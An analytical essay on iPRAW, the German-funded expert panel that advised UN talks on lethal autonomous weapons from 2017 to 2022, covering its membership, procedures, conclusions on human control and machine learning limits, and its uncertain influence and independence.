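# iPRAW, the expert panel on autonomous weapons, as a model for scientific panels on AI

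## What iPRAW was and how it worked

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was a group of about twenty researchers who advised the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons from March 2017 to 2022. The German Federal Foreign Office funded it, and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute, coordinated it. The panel had no official standing in the talks. Its members met in private, wrote short reports on technology, law and human control, and offered them to the diplomats. Governments have since started larger scientific panels on artificial intelligence, notably the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which has 40 experts. iPRAW faced some of the same design choices, such as who should sit on a panel and how members should handle disagreement, earlier and on a smaller scale.

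### The treaty, the talks and the unanimity rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause combatants needless suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describe it as an umbrella treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The first three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Later protocols cover blinding lasers and explosives left behind after a war. At the end of 2017 the treaty had 125 member states.

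Autonomous weapons first reached the UN as a human rights matter. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Righetti (2018) dates the international debate from that report. The UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs at the time wanted to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee. According to the High Representative's account in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sixteen countries in the disarmament committee supported taking it up under the CCW, which allows new protocols to be added. In *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots cited as a precedent the CCW states' pre-emptive ban on blinding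 lasers in 1995.

Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the CCW's member states formalised the talks by creating the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records the decision. Despite its name, the GGE is a body of state delegations, open to every member state. According to iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), the delegates come mainly from foreign and defence ministries, sometimes with a national expert in support. They discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a term that states had not managed to define. iPRAW used it for weapons "without sufficient human control over the selection and engagement of targets".

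The GGE, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, planned ten days of meetings for 2017 but held only five. UN accounting rules required meetings to be funded in advance, and some states had not paid their dues, so the first session was cancelled and formal talks did not begin until 13 November.

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no state objects. iPRAW also used the word "consensus", but to mean agreement among the experts on its panel.

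A single state can use the rule to slow the talks as well as stop them. The GGE recommended ten days of meetings for 2019, and some states wanted twenty. The member states settled on seven at Russia's insistence, according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*. (Boulanin was a member of iPRAW.) In 2022, the year iPRAW ended, SWP (2022) saw hardly any path to agreement in the GGE as long as Russia opposed new law.

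Four years later that judgement still held. In November 2026 seven countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and most states supported work toward a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. By two in the morning the supporters had reduced their text to a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome, two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. An advisory panel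 to such talks could persuade nearly every delegation and still change nothing in the final text.

### Mission, money and organisers

iPRAW began work in March 2017, three months after states created the GGE and eight months before the GGE first met. Because of the GGE's money trouble, the researchers got well ahead of the diplomats. They published a first report in August 2017, Dahlmann and Dickow (2017), in *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons*, held their third meeting in October and had a second report ready for the GGE's opening session.

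Each report carried a page headed "About iPRAW", and these pages are the main source on the panel's design. The version in *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) describes the panel's mission as giving the GGE independent information and advice on the military, technical, legal and ethical aspects of "practical and achievable policy initiatives". The GGE's mandate would guide the panel's work, but the panel declared itself independent of the GGE and without "any official capacity" in the CCW. So iPRAW followed the states' agenda, but the GGE had not commissioned its reports and did not have to respond to them.

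The panel had to reach the delegates on its own, and one way it did this was through side events, which are talks that outsiders hold in the same building while the delegations are in town. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes one held at the UN's Geneva offices in April 2018, where three members, all of whom worked for the institutes that organised the panel, presented its third report.

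iPRAW also set out to do more than describe the state of the science. It promised working documents on six topics (technology and existing definitions, computational systems, autonomy and human control, ethics and public perception, risks and opportunities, and law) and then a set of final recommendations on how to define LAWS and how states might regulate them. It expected to finish all this by the end of 2018.

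The Foreign Office's support came with a disclaimer that the panel's findings did not reflect the position of the German or any other government. No budget figure turned up. The 2017 and 2021 "About" pages don't give one, and SWP's *Sponsors and Funding Institutions* only lists the Foreign Office among the institute's outside supporters.

SWP is a foundation under German civil law. According to SWP's *Legal Status*, its statutes commit it to research on international politics and security "in consultation with the German Bundestag and the German government", with the aim of independent policy advice. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approves a yearly grant for SWP within the Federal Chancellery's budget. SWP reports that the grant was €13.8 million in 2017 and €16.1 million in 2022. German federal money therefore paid for both the institute and the panel, from two different budgets.

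In 2017 SWP organised the panel with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), an American laboratory that does much of its work for the US Department of Defense. By 2021 SWP was organising it alone. iPRAW did not explain on the later page when or why APL had left.

### Who sat on the panel

The November 2017 report ends with a list of twenty members, each with a job title, an employer and a place of work. They worked in thirteen countries.

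| Country | Members and employers |
|---|---|
| Germany (5) | Anja Dahlmann, Marcel Dickow and Lena Strauß (SWP); Robin Geiß (University of Glasgow); Frank Sauer (Bundeswehr University Munich) |
| United States (4) | Peter Asaro (The New School); Denise Garcia (Northeastern University); Erin Hahn and Ian MacLeod (APL) |
| Australia (1) | Deane-Peter Baker (University of New South Wales) |
| Canada (1) | AJung Moon (Open Roboethics Institute) |
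| China (1) | Dong Lin (National University of Defense Technology) |
| India (1) | Shashank Reddy (Carnegie India) |
| Israel (1) | Liran Antebi (Institute for National Security Studies) |
| Japan (1) | Heigo Sato (Takushoku University) |
| Russia (1) | Vadim Kozyulin (PIR Center for Policy Studies) |
| Singapore (1) | Kelvin Wong (IHS Janes) |
| South Africa (1) | Thompson Chengeta (University of Pretoria) |
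| South Korea (1) | David Hyunchul Shim (Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology) |
| Sweden (1) | Vincent Boulanin (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) |

The panel's twenty members represented a wide range of countries for a group that size, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India. But nine worked in Germany or the United States, and five were employees of the two organising institutes. One member was from Africa and none were from Latin America.

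The list looks more lopsided when compared with governments' positions on LAWS. Davis and Verbruggen name the 22 states that favoured a ban in 2017, among them Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Pakistan. No iPRAW member worked in any of the 22. Boulanin and colleagues name five states that preferred in 2018 to leave the law as it was: Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States. iPRAW had a member in each of these. This was a sensible choice if the aim was to get a hearing from the governments most likely to block an agreement, but it made the panel a poor sample of the CCW's membership.

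Members did not represent their governments, though, and a researcher's country does not reliably indicate their opinion. Asaro, for instance, worked in New York but also wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the United Nations recorded in 2016 as part of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. So the panel included people close to the campaign for a ban.

Nine members worked at universities, eight at think tanks or similar institutes, two at APL, and one, Wong, at a commercial publisher of defence information. No member named a ministry, an arms manufacturer or an AI company as their employer, but two worked at universities that belong to armed forces, Dong Lin in China and Sauer in Germany.

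Members' disciplines are harder to count because the list doesn't give them. iPRAW claimed backgrounds in "natural science, engineering, law, ethics, political science, and military operational analysis". Two members, the roboticists Shim and Moon, were clearly engineers. Counting everyone else at a technical institution (Dong Lin, Hahn and MacLeod) brings the number to five, which is probably generous. Geiß and Chengeta were international lawyers. The largest group, roughly nine people, came from political science and security policy: seven at foreign or security policy institutes, plus Garcia and Sauer. Non-Proliferation eLearning gives Sauer's background as political science, philosophy, sociology and international law. ICRAC, the robot arms control committee, describes Asaro as a philosopher of science, technology and media. These counts are rough, since someone at a policy institute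 may well hold a physics degree, but it would take several such cases to change the overall balance. At the Geneva side event in 2018, MacLeod also mentioned former military personnel, but the list doesn't show who they were.

iPRAW described its selection process in a single sentence, saying that participants were "selected on the basis of their expertise and the perspectives they bring" from different professions and regions. It did not disclose who selected them, whether people could apply, or whether the Foreign Office had a say. It also gave no information on terms of office, payment or conflicts of interest. For a member at a military university, it would also help to know whether the home government had approved the appointment.

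### From meeting to report

Members committed to contribute to every meeting and to the discussion in between. The panel planned to meet seven times over two years at SWP in Berlin, for two and a half days each time. The total of 17.5 days would be slightly more than the 15 days the GGE met in 2017 and 2018, and each meeting would have twenty people instead of scores of delegations.

Attendance was good but not complete. For the October 2017 meeting, on computational methods, the list marks two members as absent, Wong and Dong Lin, the panel's only member from China. The report on AI techniques that came out of that meeting still names Dong Lin as a member like any other, so being listed evidently did not mean having taken part in the discussion.

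The meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, who that person works for or who else was there. iPRAW also banned photographs, recordings and social media activity. It published its membership list, however, so membership itself was not secret. Under these rules, a researcher in Moscow or Changsha could try out an argument their government would dislike without seeing it published under their name. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check how the panel reached a conclusion or whose objection softened a sentence.

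The panel drafted its reports between meetings and published them on its own website, as papers with "agreed upon recommendations" in a series titled "Focus on". SWP staff led the drafting at least at the start. Dahlmann and Dickow, who edited the first report, both worked there.

iPRAW set a loose standard for agreement among its experts. Members would "strive to reach consensus", and in the introduction to the 2017 report the panel undertook to "highlight the major threads of debate among the members if necessary". One objector therefore could not block a report, whereas one state can block a GGE decision. But iPRAW described no voting procedure or threshold, and it did not say how large a disagreement had to be before a report mentioned it. The November 2017 report marks no passage as a disagreement. It presents its conclusions as those of the whole panel, even on questions as contested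 as whether machines can replace human judgement in an attack. The members may all have agreed, or they may have worded the report to avoid their differences. Because of the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot tell which.

Members could speak for themselves, to journalists or anyone else, about the panel's topics and their own part in it. Only questions about official iPRAW positions had to go to a steering group (the "About" page does not name its members). A member who disagreed with the panel could therefore publish that view under their own name, as long as it did not reveal what others had said in the panel's discussions.

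### What had changed by 2021

The panel was planned to last less than two years but was still running in August 2021, when its "About" page gave June 2022 as the closing date. This extended the project to more than five years. The page described the panel's mission, funder, lack of any official role, use of the Chatham House Rule and aim of consensus in much the same words as in 2017.

However, the later page omits the work plan, including the schedule of meetings, Berlin as the venue, the list of six topics and the promise of a final set of recommendations. It commits members to "the meetings" rather than "all meetings". The pandemic may explain some of these changes, though iPRAW gave no reason. The later page also drops the ban on social media activity.

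The panel's scope also changed. In 2017 the panel put the definition of LAWS first and regulation second. By 2021 the section on scope covered only regulation, which the panel took to include applying existing law as well as writing new treaties, and human control was the only issue it named. Working definitions still appeared only in the mission statement. The change fits what had happened in Geneva. Gill had steered the GGE away from definitions in 2017 because earlier talks had got stuck on them, and iPRAW had always meant to follow the GGE's mandate.

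iPRAW claimed in 2017 to represent "the diversity of views" on autonomy in weapons, but in 2021 it claimed, more modestly, to represent "a broad variety of views".

The people had changed too, but it is hard to say by how much because the 2021 report has no membership list. Its introduction credits four members with the country research. Kozyulin and Sato were on the 2017 list, but Binxin Zhang, who covered China, and Lydia Wachs were not. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan later headed the project at SWP, and her author page on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also lists the Foreign Office as the funder.

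## What the panel concluded about technology and human control

iPRAW concluded that states should regulate autonomous weapons by requiring human control over the use of force, and that arguing over the definition of "autonomy" was a distraction. The panel reached this view in stages. In 2017 it examined the software and judged it unfit to replace a commander. In 2018 and 2019 it worked out what human control would consist of, and by 2021 it was advising states on their national rules as well as on a treaty. Its main publications were:

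- *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (August 2017)
- iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (November 2017)
- *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (March 2018)
- *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* (August 2018)
- *Concluding Report* (December 2018), with recommendations to the GGE
- *Focus on Human Control* (August 2019)
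- *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS* (2020), a four-page summary of the recommendations
- *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021)
- *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (August 2021)

The panel kept working past its original closing date, which is why the fifth "Focus on" report appeared eight months after the "concluding" one.

### Why the panel avoided the term "AI"

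In its November 2017 report, iPRAW advised diplomats to say "computational methods" instead of "AI". People were using "AI" both for existing statistical techniques and for imagined machines with human-level intelligence. The panel also thought that words like "intelligence" and "learning" suggested intention and purpose that the software does not have. It wanted delegates to name the specific method they meant, because only then could they discuss what it could do.

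Most of these methods were forms of machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a statistical model to data. In supervised learning, people label many examples, the algorithm adjusts the model to reproduce the labels, and the developers then test it on examples they held back. A good test score is informative only if the data in the field resemble the test data. The panel gave the example of a neural network that has learned to classify North American birds and then has to classify penguins in Antarctica. Its training set may be huge and free of mistakes, but it contains no penguins, so nobody can predict how the network will classify them.

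This problem is worse for armies than for most users. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) point out in *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* that civilian developers can get plenty of data from the internet, but very little of it is about combat. Developers can generate artificial data, but it reflects their assumptions and is least reliable for the unpredictable interactions of a real conflict.

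The panel was less careful with the word "non-deterministic". It applied the word to machine learning in general, but also explained that developers usually freeze a system before use and that a frozen system behaves deterministically. The difficulty with a frozen system is that nobody can list in advance all the inputs it will receive. Only systems that keep adapting after deployment change their behaviour in the field, and the panel noted that engineers rarely allow this in critical systems.

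Data-driven weapons are harder to inspect. Traditional arms control often relies on auditing the weapon itself, but inspectors of a data-driven weapon would also need to examine its training data. The panel expected that there would be too much data for people to check.

### How errors add up in an attack

To see where software might enter an attack, iPRAW used the US military's targeting cycle, which has six steps:

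1. Find: search an area for possible targets.
2. Fix: identify, locate and prioritise them.
3. Track: follow the target.
4. Target: choose the weapon and the desired effect, check the law and the likely harm to civilians, and get approval.
5. Engage: strike.
6. Assess: review the effects and decide whether to strike again.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had concentrated on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. iPRAW agreed with the ICRC's assessment but found critical decisions at every step of targeting. For instance, ranking targets in a city requires understanding the context long before anyone approves a strike. At the last step, after a strike, a fighter who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, so a second strike may be a crime even if the first was not.

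The panel warned that failures could accumulate when software handles several steps in a row. It gave no figures, but if each of six steps is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 74 percent of the time. The panel was also worried about errors that are not independent. If the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier at the second step, it can then track and strike the bus without any further error, killing the passengers.

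This is a good argument for checks between the steps, but a weaker one for requiring a person to do the checking, because people also make mistakes at each step and the report does not compare the two error rates. The panel formally concluded that computational methods "likely cannot" replace human judgement, but a highlighted box beside that conclusion omitted the word "likely".

A person in the sequence may also contribute less than it seems. Dahlmann and Dickow describe assistance systems that filter sensor data and offer the operator a few options. If the operator cannot tell how the software chose them, approving one may involve little judgment.

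### Why predictability cuts both ways

A commander needs to know roughly what a weapon will do, both to plan an operation and to judge whether it is lawful. But an opponent who can also predict the weapon's behavior can trick it. iPRAW called this a paradox. The weapon could fall for tricks that would not fool a soldier. Dahlmann and Dickow, for example, cite research on "adversarial patches", printed patterns that cause an image classifier to mislabel a scene.

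A weapon's predictability helps the enemy only to the extent that the enemy knows how the weapon behaves. An army can keep its test results and training data secret, so its own commanders can predict the weapon better than the enemy can. That advantage probably shrinks with use, as opponents see how the weapon responds. The panel added that a weapon with consistent test results isn't necessarily robust, meaning able to avoid unintended results when conditions change or the data are poor.

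States still disagree about how much predictability to require. An earlier version of the GGE's draft text called on states to ensure that the effects of LAWS were "adequately predictable". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of this language and asked for its return.

iPRAW drew a legal conclusion from the uncertainty as well. It argued that LAWS create a new risk of violating the "precautionary principle", under which people must act to prevent irrevocable harm even before the science is certain. It cited Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but that article is narrower: it obliges attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The panel's argument therefore works better as a reason for new law than as a reading of existing law. It also asked whether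 commanders using such weapons owe a higher standard of precaution than usual, and left the question open.

### What human control consists of

In its third report, *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS*, the panel concluded that an operator needs enough control for the attack to reflect that person's intention, since otherwise nobody can properly hold the operator responsible. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) similarly argue in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* that blaming a commander for a weapon's effects makes sense only if the commander could foresee them.

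iPRAW built its concept of human control on the ICRC's definition. It has two elements, situational understanding and the option to intervene, and a weapon must provide for both in its design and allow both in use. The table fills in this two-by-two grid from iPRAW's statement to the GGE in 2019 and from Digital Watch's account of the panel's presentation in April 2018.

| | Control by design | Control in use |
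|---|---|---|
| **Situational understanding** | The interface shows what mode the weapon is in and lets the operator see why it produced a given result. | The operator follows the surroundings (civilians arriving, a fighter surrendering) and watches the weapon for malfunctions or hacking. |
| **Intervention** | The weapon has controls for stepping in. If it fails, it stops using force at once and shows the operator what to do. | Procedures leave the operator enough time to step in and take back control. |

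Each cell depends on the others. If a school bus drives into the area, for example, the operator needs both a video feed that shows the bus and a button that stops the weapon.

The requirement in the top left cell is that the weapon's design let operators understand why it had produced a specific outcome, though the panel did not expect them to understand the software. In 2017 the panel had thought it unclear whether research on "explainable AI" could make this possible for neural networks. The requirement therefore depended on a research problem that the panel itself regarded as unsolved.

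The grid let the panel stop arguing about degrees of autonomy. At the 2018 presentation, Marcel Dickow said that technically a weapon has no sliding scale of autonomy and can only switch between automated and manual modes. The human role is what varies. At one end of his range, an operator frequently updates their understanding of the situation and has to act to start the attack. At the other end, the operator has no immediate view of the situation or way to intervene immediately. In *Stepping back from the brink*, another member, Sauer, objects to the word "autonomy" because it makes machines sound like people who can reason and take responsibility. He says a new law would likely impose a duty to keep meaningful human control, not prohibit a category of weapons.

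Some states had suggested that more human control might make weapons less precise. In its 2019 statement, iPRAW replied that precision describes how well a weapon hits a target that someone has already chosen. It asked for examples of autonomy improving the choice of target. It also argued that automation could increase human control, because more frequent updates give an operator a better view of the situation and more time to act.

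### Two weapons with the same function

In the same statement, the panel asked delegates to imagine two weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The first shoots down incoming munitions. The second also fires back at the place they came from.

People can make most of the important decisions about the interceptor beforehand. Its designers can restrict it to objects that move like shells or missiles, and an operator can supervise it while it is running. The target is a munition in flight, so the weapon does not have to identify civilians.

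The counterattack has a different target. The enemy may have fired from a hospital roof or a crowded street, or may have already left. Somebody has to understand the situation at that place and make a legal judgement before the weapon fires. Good design and general supervision can't replace that judgement, because the relevant facts did not exist when the engineers built the weapon or the operator switched it on.

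A definition based on function or autonomy would put a missile shield in the same category as a weapon that strikes towns unsupervised. Banning that category would outlaw the shield, and permitting it would allow the strikes. This is the panel's best argument for regulating the type of control instead of the type of weapon.

A rule on human control is harder to write because the amount of control needed depends on the situation. Dahlmann and colleagues name three factors that determine how much is enough: the limits set for the attack, such as its target and time frame; the target's surroundings; and the interaction between operator and machine. A weapon defending against missiles on the open sea probably needs less supervision than one stopping fighters from crossing a land border. They judge that MANTIS, a German air defence system, is under sufficient human control in many contexts, even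 in the mode that runs without human intervention. Another government could use the same three factors to approve a much more dangerous weapon.

### Boxed autonomy

Boxed autonomy is the idea that if people can make the important decisions beforehand for an interceptor, perhaps they can do the same for other weapons by restricting where, when and against what the weapon may act. In November 2017 iPRAW accepted that such limits might reduce some legal problems but remained critical, because they could create a false sense of security.

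It objected that conditions inside the box change. Civilians may walk in, or fighters already there may surrender or be wounded. The weapon would have to detect these changes and respond, so it would still need to distinguish civilians from fighters and fighters from people who have stopped fighting, which the box was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection is strong for a village, but much weaker for an empty stretch of sea over ten minutes, where people can be fairly sure beforehand that nobody will arrive. Dahlmann and Dickow acknowledge such cases in simple surroundings with no humans present, but warn that people often generalise from them. An opponent can also change tactics and invalidate the assumption that made the box safe.

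At the 2018 presentation, Anja Dahlmann treated boxed autonomy as the lowest level of human control in the panel's range. Operators would gather the information and set the safeguards in advance. The weapon would follow predefined failure modes if it detected a problem, but these do not cover problems it fails to detect.

By 2019 the panel was making a narrower criticism, which was less serious than its 2017 objection. iPRAW told the GGE that limits on time and space might help a commander reduce harmful effects within those limits, but did not make the weapon more predictable. This is strictly true, since the limits don't change the weapon's software. But a commander mostly needs to predict the outcome of an attack, and tight limits rule out many bad outcomes.

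### What the panel asked of states and what it left open

The 2017 report's preliminary recommendations were that regulation should address which decisions people may delegate, and should require commanders to think ahead, set boundaries for the weapon and the mission, and oversee the mission while it runs. It should also identify when an operator must take part in the decision.

The panel took a firmer position at the end of 2018. Summarising it for the GGE a few months later, iPRAW said that doing nothing was not a viable option and that national weapon reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful, were not enough on their own. It said states should regulate, with human control as the foundation. The *Building Blocks* paper of 2021 kept that focus and divided the work into the challenges a regulation should address, the human element, and the elements of the legal and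 operational framework.

The August 2021 report looked at what governments had done at home. iPRAW compared China, Japan, Russia, the United States, and Germany together with the European Union, and found few rules that dealt directly with LAWS. In Germany and Japan the economics ministries had played key roles in drafting the national AI strategies, which barely mentioned military uses. The panel asked states to:

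- check whether their weapon reviews and tests suit systems that depend on software and training data
- share good practice on testing, rules of engagement and the training of operators
- rethink export controls, which were designed for hardware and are insufficient for software

These requests are more practical than those of 2017, and a state could act on most of them without waiting for the GGE to agree. They don't settle how much human control is enough. The 2019 report, *Focus on Human Control*, identified remaining conceptual questions and discussed how human decisions relate to the legal concept of an "attack". This matters because one human decision at the start of an operation lasting days might satisfy the law if the whole operation counts as one attack, but would not if each strike is a separate attack. In 2021 Dahlmann and colleagues concluded that no final definition of human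 control would fit every scenario.

States have not settled whether direct control is necessary either. The GGE's chair first put that question to delegations in March 2025, and it was among the questions Human Rights Watch (2025) responded to in May.

### How two technical judgements of 2017 have lasted

Part of the case for human control does not depend on what machines can do. Dahlmann and Dickow argue that even if engineers could turn the law into machine rules, a human would remain the legal subject and so must make the decision. Drawing on the panel's ethics report, they add that a machine does not understand mortality, so letting it choose whom to kill violates the victim's dignity. Dahlmann and colleagues also describe the opposing view, which considers only results and holds that autonomous weapons would justify the violation if they saved many lives. On that view, the case for human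 control depends heavily on whether the panel was right about the technology.

In November 2017 iPRAW expected that time-critical uses of complex computational methods would "remain a challenge" for some time, because the methods needed massive processing power and specialised chips were at an early stage. "For some time" is too vague to refute easily, but the judgement is out of date. The panel's coordinators, Dahlmann and Dickow, were moving away from it by March 2019, when they wrote that LAWS could react much faster than humans, or soon would. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) urged the GGE to use evidence from the real-world use of autonomous capabilities and warned that battlefield results could speed up their spread. By 2025 the necessary computing power fitted on a cheap drone, and Ukraine was equipping small attack drones with onboard image recognition that could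 steer the last stretch to a target after an operator had picked it, even if the radio link failed.

The panel's other judgement was too strong. It said that distinguishing civilians, or fighters who had surrendered or been wounded, "will not be possible" with the methods it had described, which included deep neural networks. The argument about penguins shows that such a network may fail unpredictably on unfamiliar data. That is a good reason not to trust it, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible. The panel also repeated doubts about whether deep learning would keep improving with scale. It did keep improving, and current models can describe an unfamiliar photograph and answer questions about it.

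That does not mean a weapon can now recognise surrender. The Ukrainian drones do not test this, because a person picks the target. Recognising surrender is much harder than describing a clear photograph, because it means judging what someone intends within seconds, perhaps at night or through smoke, when an enemy has reason to fake it. Settling the question would require error rates for the weapon under those conditions and for soldiers in the same situations. A government that wants to rely on such a weapon should have to produce these figures first.

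## What effect the panel had, and how independent it was

iPRAW's main idea did well in Geneva: by 2026 the GGE's draft report required human judgement and control over LAWS. But it is hard to show that iPRAW had much to do with this. The Red Cross, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and several campaign groups were making similar arguments, sometimes through people who also sat on the panel.

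### How the panel reached delegates

The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the main ways outside experts contributed: seats in national delegations, panels of speakers invited by the chair, side events, and open calls for papers on the CCW website. iPRAW used side events. A place on the chair's panels would have let it address the whole meeting, but none of the nine experts who spoke on them in 2018 was on iPRAW's membership list from November 2017.

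iPRAW appears in the report as one of 27 universities, institutes and other bodies that attended. SIPRI, where Boulanin worked, is on the same list, and ICRAC, for which Asaro spoke, is on a separate list of campaign groups. These members had a way to reach delegates without the panel.

By 2019 iPRAW was also making statements at GGE meetings. In the statement that compared two weapons with the same function, it commented on numbered paragraphs of the delegates' draft. The panel usually wrote about a single operator or commander, but it made its concept easier for delegates to use by telling the GGE that it applied just as well when several people share authority over an attack.

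Members also met officials at smaller events. In February 2020 the Brazilian foreign ministry and navy held a one-day seminar in Rio de Janeiro to help governments prepare for that year's GGE. According to the programme in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (FUNAG is a foundation linked to the ministry), Dahlmann spoke about human control on a panel with officials from the US State Department and the Japanese foreign ministry. Janis Karklins, the GGE's chair for 2020, spoke at the opening. The seminar may have spread the panel's ideas further than another report would have, though there is no record of what the officials took from it.

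The panel's papers also went beyond the GGE's agenda. *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), for example, applied control by design and control in use to the arms trade. The panel also had a direct channel to the German government, because Dahlmann, Dickow and later Hoffberger-Pippan wrote SWP papers with recommendations for German ministries on human control.

### Who took up its terms

The clearest endorsement came on 26 March 2019, when Peter Asaro read a statement to the GGE on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC (2019) welcomed the iPRAW report's suggestion to distinguish control by design from control in use. It preferred this distinction to phrases like "in the loop", which it considered too crude.

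This is weak evidence of influence. Asaro was a member of iPRAW, so he was partly welcoming his own panel's work, and the statement does not mention his membership. ICRAC also gave the terms a stricter meaning than iPRAW did. It wanted designers to make weapons incapable of operating without meaningful human control, and a person to have full awareness of the target area and time to deliberate before "each and every attack". The missile interceptor that iPRAW considered acceptable would probably fail that test, since nobody deliberates over each incoming shell.

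In its 2019 statement, iPRAW remarked that delegates had been using "situational understanding", "intervention" and similar terms for several days. The panel was describing its own success, and these terms are fairly ordinary in discussions of military operations.

Three points in the GGE's 2018 report also resemble points iPRAW had already made. The GGE warned against treating weapons as if they were people, doubted that technical criteria alone could set a threshold for autonomy, and noted that autonomy can enter at any point in the targeting cycle. But it did not attribute these points to anyone, and in the same passage it described autonomy as "a spectrum", which Dickow had disputed at the April side event.

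Brazil's working paper of August 2020 is a useful test of iPRAW's influence because Brazil had hosted Dahlmann six months earlier. Much of it could have come from iPRAW. Brazil called human control the cornerstone of the GGE's work, warned that the search for a definition could become a "conceptual trap", and asked that people be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and deactivate them. Brazil would allow more autonomy against incoming missiles than in an offensive. But it cited a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), not iPRAW, for its definition and its analysis of human control. This is only one government's paper, and other governments may have cited iPRAW.

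Academic citations wouldn't settle what effect the panel had, because its own members wrote some of the articles that use its terms. Sauer, Asaro and Boulanin all wrote about autonomous weapons under their own names.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

The ICRC and SIPRI's scheme for human control became widely accepted, while iPRAW's grid of design and use did not. The ICRC and SIPRI sorted control into three kinds: limits on the weapon itself, limits on the environment where it operates, and interaction between the person and the machine. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writes that people now widely consider these three to be practical limits on autonomous weapons.

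However, the ICRC-SIPRI report's lead author, Boulanin, had been on iPRAW since at least 2017. A year after the report came out, Dahlmann and two SWP colleagues used nearly the same three factors to judge how much control a weapon needs. Boulanin may have carried ideas from the panel to SIPRI or the other way around. Outsiders can't find out which, because iPRAW met under the Chatham House Rule.

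The wording of the later drafts has a similarly mixed origin. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) explain in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the United States preferred "human judgment" to "human control". American officials took "control" to mean direct manual intervention in the weapon, and they wanted to control its effects instead. In 2021 the ICRC began to write "human control and judgement". The three SWP researchers, who described themselves as leading figures in iPRAW, advised Germany to adopt that phrase. By December 2025 the GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one iPRAW preferred.

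iPRAW's most plausible contribution was timing. It offered delegates a worked-out account of human control in March 2018, two years before the ICRC-SIPRI report. The GGE would probably have reached similar language without it, given that the panel had built its own concept on the ICRC's definition.

### Did Germany get the advice it wanted?

There are good reasons to doubt the panel's independence. The German Foreign Office paid for it, a German institute with federal funding ran it, and iPRAW never disclosed who chose the members. The German ambassador, Michael Biontino, gave the closing remarks at the side event in April 2018. According to Digital Watch, he warned that computational methods depend on the quality of their data and can fail, which makes human judgement crucial in the targeting cycle. The panel had made the same argument five months earlier. He may have learned it from the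 panel, but a sceptical delegate could easily have thought the scientists were there to help present German policy.

The recommendations were also convenient for Germany. In 2017 France and Germany had proposed a political declaration as a compromise between a treaty and no action. According to the GGE's 2018 report, such a declaration would affirm principles like the need for human control. Because iPRAW counted applying existing law as regulation, Germany could accept the panel's call for regulation without changing its position.

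The panel's disclaimer doesn't answer these doubts, because it covered only the findings and not the choice of members and topics. The membership answers them better, because it would have been hard to get a German position past researchers from Russia, China, Israel and the United States, as well as someone close to the campaign for a ban. But SWP staff did have the advantage of leading the early drafting.

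The strongest evidence of independence is that Germany and the panel's researchers disagreed:

- In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow told the government that it should first define "human control" if it wanted to outlaw LAWS, for instance in a defence ministry strategy. They described political thinking on the subject in Germany as "still in its infancy". Three years later Germany still had no national position, which Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought might be due to differences between the foreign and defence ministries.
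- Also in 2019, iPRAW warned the GGE that trying to separate automation from autonomy could become a distraction. In 2021 Germany backed a French definition that did something very similar. It would ban "fully" autonomous weapons, which can change their own strategic mission, and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, which act within a framework that people have set.
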